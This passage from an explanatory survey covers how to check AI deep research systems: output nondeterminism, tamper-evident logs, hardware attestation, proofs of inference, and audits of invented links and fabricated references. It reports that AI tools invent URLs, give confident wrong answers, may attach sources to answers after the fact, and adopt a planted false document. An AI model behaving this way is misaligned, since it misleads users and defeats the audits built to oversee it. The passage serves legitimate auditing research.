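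Search results are a larger source of variation. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that a search engine returned noticeably different results for the same query within a short interval, and the differences were greater a week later. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times. They compared the sets of web addresses *A* and *B* cited in each pair of reports with the Jaccard index:

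*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The overlap between two reports' sources is the number of web addresses both cite, divided by the number that either cites. The median was just over 0.01. A typical report cited 79 addresses, so two reports would share about two. The names of organisations, products and other entities overlapped more, with a median of 0.12. These figures come from only one question, and different pages may support the same claim. Still, someone who reran the question to check a report would have seen almost entirely different sources.

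Saving the inputs removes much of this variation. In *TaxoBench* (2026), one of the main scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.43 percentage points over three runs when the inputs stayed fixed. The score varied more when the systems ran their own searches.

Whether a run can be replayed also depends on how its saved files are organised. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested replay on 44 runs of a system that develops financial strategies. All 44 could be replayed from records sorted by stage and linked together, but none could be replayed from the same files without that structure. The replay repeated the ordinary calculations but reused a proposal that a model had made in the original run, so it did not test whether the model would make the same proposal again.

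### Why identical inputs give different outputs

An LLM may give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, where the choice of tokens involves no randomness. This is because computers round numbers, and the order of addition affects the rounding. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

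Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a calculation can give the same result every time it runs on one batch but a different result when the batch changes. A fixed random seed doesn't prevent this, because it controls only deliberate randomness. The date in the lighthouse answer could therefore depend on how busy the server is.

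Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. They counted how often its preferred next token changed in 32,640 predictions:

| Number format | Changed tokens |
|---|---|
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 320 |
| 16-bit (float16) | 45 |
| 32-bit | 0 |

In a separate float16 test, every change occurred where the two leading tokens had almost equal scores. Such near-ties made up only 4.3% of predictions, but one changed token can alter the rest of an answer. On mathematical problems, 53.8% of answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. Extra training to widen the gap between the leading tokens' scores reduced this to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

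A model can be made to repeat its outputs exactly, but this takes more computation. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of addition and got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. This added about 61.5% computing overhead, which another team later reduced to about 34%. The method does not cover differences between types of chip. Cooper and colleagues wrote software that gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips for the model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than the best earlier method.

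An auditor who has the weights and such software can check an answer by running the model again. For a closed model, only the provider can do this.

### Comparing many runs

A single rerun is weak evidence when exact repetition is impossible. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave AI agents the same financial data several times. Two runs reached different conclusions 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on the model. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues repeated one of their program searches eight times with the same starting programs and random seed, and 23 of the 120 puzzles still received different scores.

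A better comparison repeats both versions many times. Suppose the lighthouse pipeline gives 1931 in 18 of 20 runs with Passage A and in 13 of 20 without it. The shares are *p*₁ = 0.90 and *p*₂ = 0.65, and with *n* runs of each version the standard error of the difference is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*) ≈ 0.13

The difference of 0.25 is only about two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. If 200 runs of each version gave the same shares, the standard error would be 0.04, and there would be little doubt that the difference is real.

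Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that, for coding agents on a benchmark of 500 tasks, it takes about nine runs to detect a gain of two percentage points and about 36 to detect a gain of one point. Many published comparisons of pipelines use far fewer runs.

Agreement between runs shows that a system is consistent, but it doesn't show that the system used its sources, because a model that always recalls the same date from memory will also give the same answer on every run.

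### Tamper-evident logs

Replay also assumes that the saved record is genuine. The usual protection is a hash, a short string computed from a piece of data that changes if any part of the data changes. In a hash chain, the hash of each log entry *eᵢ* also covers the previous hash:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*eᵢ*, *hᵢ*₋₁)

Suppose someone edits the lighthouse log to remove the harbour archive from the list of pages that *filter* rejected. The entry's hash no longer matches the stored hash, and replacing the stored hash breaks the link to the next entry. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version of the check, in which a program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first mismatch.

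A company that controls the whole log could recompute every hash after an edit. To prevent this, it has to deposit a hash somewhere it cannot change, such as with an outside timestamping service. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, use a public blockchain:

1. The recorder adds each of the agent's actions to a hash chain.
2. It takes a group of, say, 100 entries and combines their hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree.
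3. It combines the final hash with that of the previous group and publishes the result.
4. To check one entry, an auditor needs only that entry and the few hashes that connect it to the published one.

This adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, and publication costs $2.30 per 100,000 actions. A research run with 200 actions would take about a hundredth of a second longer and need 100 kilobytes more storage. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 kilobytes. Overhead is therefore a poor reason to leave a log unprotected.

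In tests on artificial workloads, the recorder detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different people different versions of the record. But it protects only the information it receives, and Bindschaedler and colleagues state that it does not aim to record everything. They also state that it cannot guarantee the truth of entries written after someone has taken over the machine. They chose not to record the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid it.

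Signatures and timestamps also have limits as proof. Seyedkazemi Ardebili explains that a signature proves possession of a key, and that anyone can create a key. The signature identifies a company only if someone trustworthy has confirmed that the key belongs to it. A timestamp from a trusted service shows that the record existed by a certain time. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that none of this automatically proves that a record's contents are true.

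To find missing entries, an auditor needs a record that the agent does not write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented example of a firm whose policy requires a person to approve the documents its agent emails to outsiders. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window. The mail server shows that the email went out, but the authorization server, which issues the official approvals, has no approval for it. The agent's log could be intact and still wrongly suggest that the email was properly approved. For the lighthouse run, the search provider's list of queries could show a search that the pipeline never logged.

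### Attested hardware

A protected log can show that a company recorded a model's name, but not that this model ran. Attested hardware offers better evidence. It uses a processor with a protected area that even the owner of the machine is not supposed to be able to read or alter:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip.
2. When the protected area starts, the chip computes a hash of the software in it, which can include the model's weights.
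3. A user sends a random number. The chip signs this number together with the hash and a public key from inside the protected area, so nobody can reuse an old reply.
4. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hash against the published hash of the expected software.
5. The software signs its answers with the matching private key, which never leaves the protected area.

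If these checks succeed, the user has good evidence that this software produced the answer from this input. The model runs once, as usual, so the method needs far less computing than a cryptographic proof. But the user has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip's protection. Someone also has to inspect the software behind the hash, because the hash identifies the code but doesn't show what it does.

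For the lighthouse question, the protected area could contain the *write* step and its three passages. This would not show that the county history site published Passage A. It also would not show what the *filter* step had discarded, unless that step ran in a protected area too.

### Proofs of inference

Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to trust the hardware. They work roughly as follows:

1. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them.
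2. It translates the model's calculation into a large system of equations.
3. After answering, it produces a proof that some set of weights matches the commitment and turns this input into this output.
4. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or rerunning the model. A proof that keeps the weights secret in this way is called a zero-knowledge proof.

Step 3 is difficult because it takes so much computation. These systems handle addition and multiplication well, but neural networks also contain non-linear activations, functions that cannot be written as simple weighted sums and that need many more equations. Guo (2026) measured an overhead of 110 to 190 times for each activation in *The Deterministic Horizon*. At that rate, one second of such work would take about two to three minutes to prove. The overhead for a whole answer would differ, depending on how much of the calculation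 is non-linear. Larger models and longer texts need more activations, and a deep research run makes many model calls. At the same overhead, proving the output of a small entailment checker would be much more practical than proving every call in such a run.

If an auditor is allowed to see the weights, rerunning the model with a fixed order of addition takes far less computation than producing a proof. Proofs are therefore most useful when the weights are secret and the user does not trust the provider's hardware.

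Neither attestation nor a proof shows how many answers the company generated. It could generate ten, choose the one it preferred and provide valid evidence for that one. A complete, protected log of runs would reveal this.

### A genuine run with a false explanation

Even if the lighthouse answer comes with a protected log, a hardware attestation and a valid proof, the model could still have taken 1931 from memory and attached Passage A afterwards. The proof covers every multiplication in the model call, including any used to recall the date, but does not identify which ones mattered. Like a log, it can show that the model wrote "the county history is the more authoritative", but not that the model chose the date for that reason.

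Authentication is more useful for explanations when combined with an experiment. An outside auditor testing a closed model normally has to trust the company about which model ran. The auditor could instead request one run with the original passages and another in which every passage gives 1907, then use attestation or proofs to confirm that both runs used the same weights and settings. If the answer changed to 1907, the auditor would know that this model followed the edited passages. As with any substitution test, the result would not show what the model had relied on in the original run.

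## Audits of deployed systems and published documents

Most people who check a commercial product have no logs or model weights, only the finished answer and its links. They can look for three faults in a citation, which in the lighthouse report might be:

- The source does not exist, because the link leads to a county history page that nobody ever published.
- The source exists but does not support the claim, as when the report cites Passage C, about the storm, for the date of the electric lamp.
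- The source supports the claim but is unreliable, because the county historian misread a ledger.

### Links that lead nowhere

In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The Tow Center gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results. The AI tools often gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining to answer. Some invented links or cited copies of the article on other sites, and paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. The test covered a narrower task than researching a question, but one with a clear right answer.

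In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted bad links on a larger scale. They tested whether each cited address opened and, if it didn't, looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They called a failed address "stale" if the archive had a copy and "hallucinated" if it did not.

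They applied this test to ten systems' answers to the 100 questions in *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Between 5% and 18% of addresses failed, and between 3% and 13% had no archived copy. These are six of the ten systems:

| System | Addresses | Failed | No archived copy | Archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
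| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%). But they tested only two such agents, and almost three quarters of the agents' addresses came from Gemini. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its addresses, a lower rate than the average model with ordinary search.

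They also describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, which is doubtful. The Wayback Machine misses many real pages, and any that disappeared before being archived would count as invented. The measured rate could therefore be too high for a system that cites obscure pages.

Three newer models answered expert questions from 32 fields, and 8.2% of the 168,021 URLs they cited failed. For the three models combined, the failure rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate was 17.4% in healthcare, where a bad reference could do more harm than in most fields.

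### Repairing links

Rao and colleagues also wrote a small program, urlhealth, that tests an address and searches the archive for it. They let the three newer models call it while answering 435 questions, so that the models could replace bad links before finishing:

| Model | Failed links before | Failed links after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

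This is a large improvement for a simple tool, though the final rates probably underestimate how many links are bad. The program could not classify 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share held for each model, another 1% to 2% of links would be bad. The improvement also depends on the model acting on the warnings. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links were bad.

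The experiment measured whether links worked, not whether the linked pages supported the claims. A model that replaces a dead link after writing a sentence may also be post-rationalizing, which is harder for readers to notice than a dead link.

### Why benchmark scores differ

Scores for whether citations support their claims also varied widely in two 2025 audits, from 31% to 94%, partly because the audits counted differently. Du and colleagues had a language model extract each statement and its cited URL, merge statements that repeated the same fact from the same page, and judge whether the page supported each statement. They defined citation accuracy as the share of statement-URL pairs in each report that were supported, averaged over all tasks. On 100 pairs, the model agreed with 96% of people's "support" labels and 92% of their "not support" labels.

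The four deep research products scored from 78% (OpenAI) to 90% (Perplexity), and twelve models with ordinary search scored from 39% to 94%. Rao and colleagues summarize the results as 78% to 94%, which combines the lowest score in the first group with the highest in the second.

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, grades reports against checklists that experts wrote for each of 100 tasks. On average, about five of a checklist's 39 items concern citations, and these mostly reward citing the right primary documents. The best system's 65% for citation quality, which Rao and colleagues quote, is therefore the share of available marks it earned, not the share of its citations that were correct. Perplexity's own product came first overall, although the company had chosen requests that had seemed to leave its users dissatisfied, which should have made the test harder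 for its product.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public systems on 303 questions. More than half were debate questions with a built-in slant, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. GPT-5 judged whether each listed source supported each statement, and citation accuracy was the share of citations whose source supported the statement citing it. GPT-5's judgements correlated with people's at only 0.62 on 100 test cases.

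The paper reports a range of 40% to 80%, but its results table shows 50% to 79% for deep research products and 31% for GPT-5 with ordinary search. The Gemini figures need particular caution because Gemini's score is 50.3% in the table but 40.3% in the text, and the table implies that its average report cited about 28 different sources using only about five citations.

| | Answers collected | Tasks | What the score measures | Result |
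|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | April–May 2025 | 100 expert research tasks, half in Chinese | Cited pages that support the statement, without repetitions | 78–90% for deep research products |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | August 2025 | 303 debate and expert questions | Citations that support the statement | 50–79% for deep research products |
| *DRACO* | Published February 2026 | 100 difficult user requests | Marks for citing suitable primary sources | 65% for the best system |

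The same report could get a different score under each definition. Suppose a report gives a lighthouse's date three times, each time citing Passage A, which supports it. The report also says the lighthouse used oil and cites Passage B, which doesn't mention oil. Three of the four citations are supported, so the report would score 75% under DeepTRACE. It would score 50% under DeepResearch Bench, which would merge the three repetitions into one. Under DRACO, it might get no marks for citations if the checklist required citing the harbour authority's records.

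Perplexity's deep research product scored 90% on DeepResearch Bench and 58% in DeepTRACE a few months later. The product may have got worse, but the two evaluations also used different questions, judges and counting rules. *DRBench Pro* (2026) warns that comparisons across benchmarks must account for differences in settings, model versions and definitions.

Some measures also penalize missing citations. In *DREAM* (2026), an open-source agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.78 for citation integrity, mainly because it rarely attributed claims to sources. It still had the highest factuality score of the three agents tested, at 58.15.

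### Later results

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 newer models, each running as a research agent. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported the specific facts only 39% to 77% of the time:

| Model | Links that worked | Relevant pages | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
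| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both did worse than their predecessors, so the scores have not improved steadily. The counting rules are also stricter, so the scores can't show whether citations have become less accurate since 2025. Under these rules, a citation at the end of a passage applies to all the uncited sentences before it, and a fact fails if the judge is uncertain. The relevance judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the fact judge was given the same shortened text, it would have missed any support further down.

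The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions Onweller and colleagues describe. The models' success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, correspond to whole numbers out of 30 but not out of 130.

Onweller and colleagues also tested the effect of raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150. The share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The share of working links and the relevance of the linked pages barely changed, so a long list of working links is poor evidence that a report is accurate. The researchers suggest that the models struggle to keep track of so much material. Longer research may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

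### Sources that support a false claim

These support scores don't measure whether the source is right. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark yet checks the whole chain of claim, citation, passage and the source's reliability. DRACO's preference for primary documents partly addresses reliability, but primary documents can also contain mistakes.

*DRNOISE* (2026) tested how agents handle an unreliable source by adding one plausible false document to the material they could find. Agents often adopted its conclusion on tasks they had previously solved, sometimes even after they had already retrieved evidence that disproved it. In the lighthouse case, an agent might accept 1925 from a single convincing page over the date in the county history and the visitor guide. The citation could then have support, and even be faithful, although the date was wrong. Stronger checking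 by the agents recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

### Invented references in published papers

Researchers have also looked for invented sources in documents that people have published. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The audit had five steps:

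1. Search for each reference's title in two large indexes of academic work. This matched 95.1% of references.
2. Use a language model to remove references to non-academic sources, which left 2.33% without a match.
3. Extract the remaining titles again and repeat the search, which left 1.54%.
4. Look up the rest on Google Scholar.
5. Compare the share still unmatched with the share before chatbots became common, and count only the increase.

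The last step matters because typing errors and gaps in the indexes have always left some references unmatched. Suppose 0.5% of references had no match before chatbots and 0.9% had none afterwards. Of a million new references, 9,000 would have no match, but the method would attribute only 4,000 of them to AI.

By August 2025, the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central, or about 12,700 invented references a month in total. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 for the year, assuming the trends continued until December.

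They call this figure conservative because the check tolerates misspellings and counts only titles that do not exist. A real title with invented authors would pass, as would a title that several papers cite on Google Scholar, even if nobody can find the work. The check will become less reliable as invented references spread from one paper to another.

The figure is still not a strict minimum, because it assumes that ordinary matching errors stayed at their old level and includes four months of projections. Nearly two thirds of the monthly total also comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined only a 10% sample. The figure is also not an error rate for research products, because the researchers could not identify which tool an author used or whether that tool searched the web.

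An audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues found far fewer cases, about 4,000 in 97.1 million references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) gives the total as 4,046, while Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* gives 4,406. The Lancet audit covered only references with a DOI or PubMed number, so it would have missed fabricated references that had neither. It also counted individual fabrications instead of estimating an overall increase. Both audits still found a rise. In the Lancet data, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

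An audit's own errors can far outnumber the fabricated citations it is meant to count. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) re-examined an earlier finding that 17% of citations in 50 AI survey papers could not be traced. Most of the apparent fabrications came from errors in reading the PDFs. After a manual check, only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) proved to be fabricated, 11 of them in two papers. Subtracting a baseline, as Zhao and colleagues did, removes such errors only if they stay constant over time.

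### What the output cannot reveal

These audits check whether cited sources exist and support the claims they are cited for, so they can only set an upper limit on the share of citations that are faithful. A page that never existed cannot have influenced an answer, and an unsupported citation is unfaithful by definition. If 77% of a product's citations have support, at most 77% can be faithful. The true share could be much lower, because some of the supported citations may be post-rationalized.

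A dead link is harder to interpret because the system may have read the page before it disappeared, in which case the citation could have been faithful. Rao and colleagues found no stale links from four OpenAI models and suggested that these models were generating addresses without retrieving them, but acknowledged that they could not confirm this without access to the retrieval system.

DeepTRACE's "source necessity" measure finds the smallest set of listed sources that supports every supported statement, then reports the share of listed sources in that set. Despite its name, it does not test whether a source influenced the answer. If Passages A and B both support a date, only one is needed to support it, regardless of which one the model relied on. Testing influence would require rerunning the system with a passage removed or altered, which most commercial products don't allow outsiders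 to do.

Outsiders also lack full run records. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used such records to look for errors that may not be visible in the final answer.

### Whether readers open citations

Few people seem to open the links in AI answers. Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* and found that they clicked a link in the AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. People who request a long research report may check its sources more carefully than people doing a quick search.

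In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Participants reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust. Checking may have revealed problems, or people who already distrusted an answer may have been more likely to check its citations.

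Fok and Weld's case for checkable explanations depends on someone checking them, and professional reviewers catch only some non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. When they followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals, 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there after peer review.
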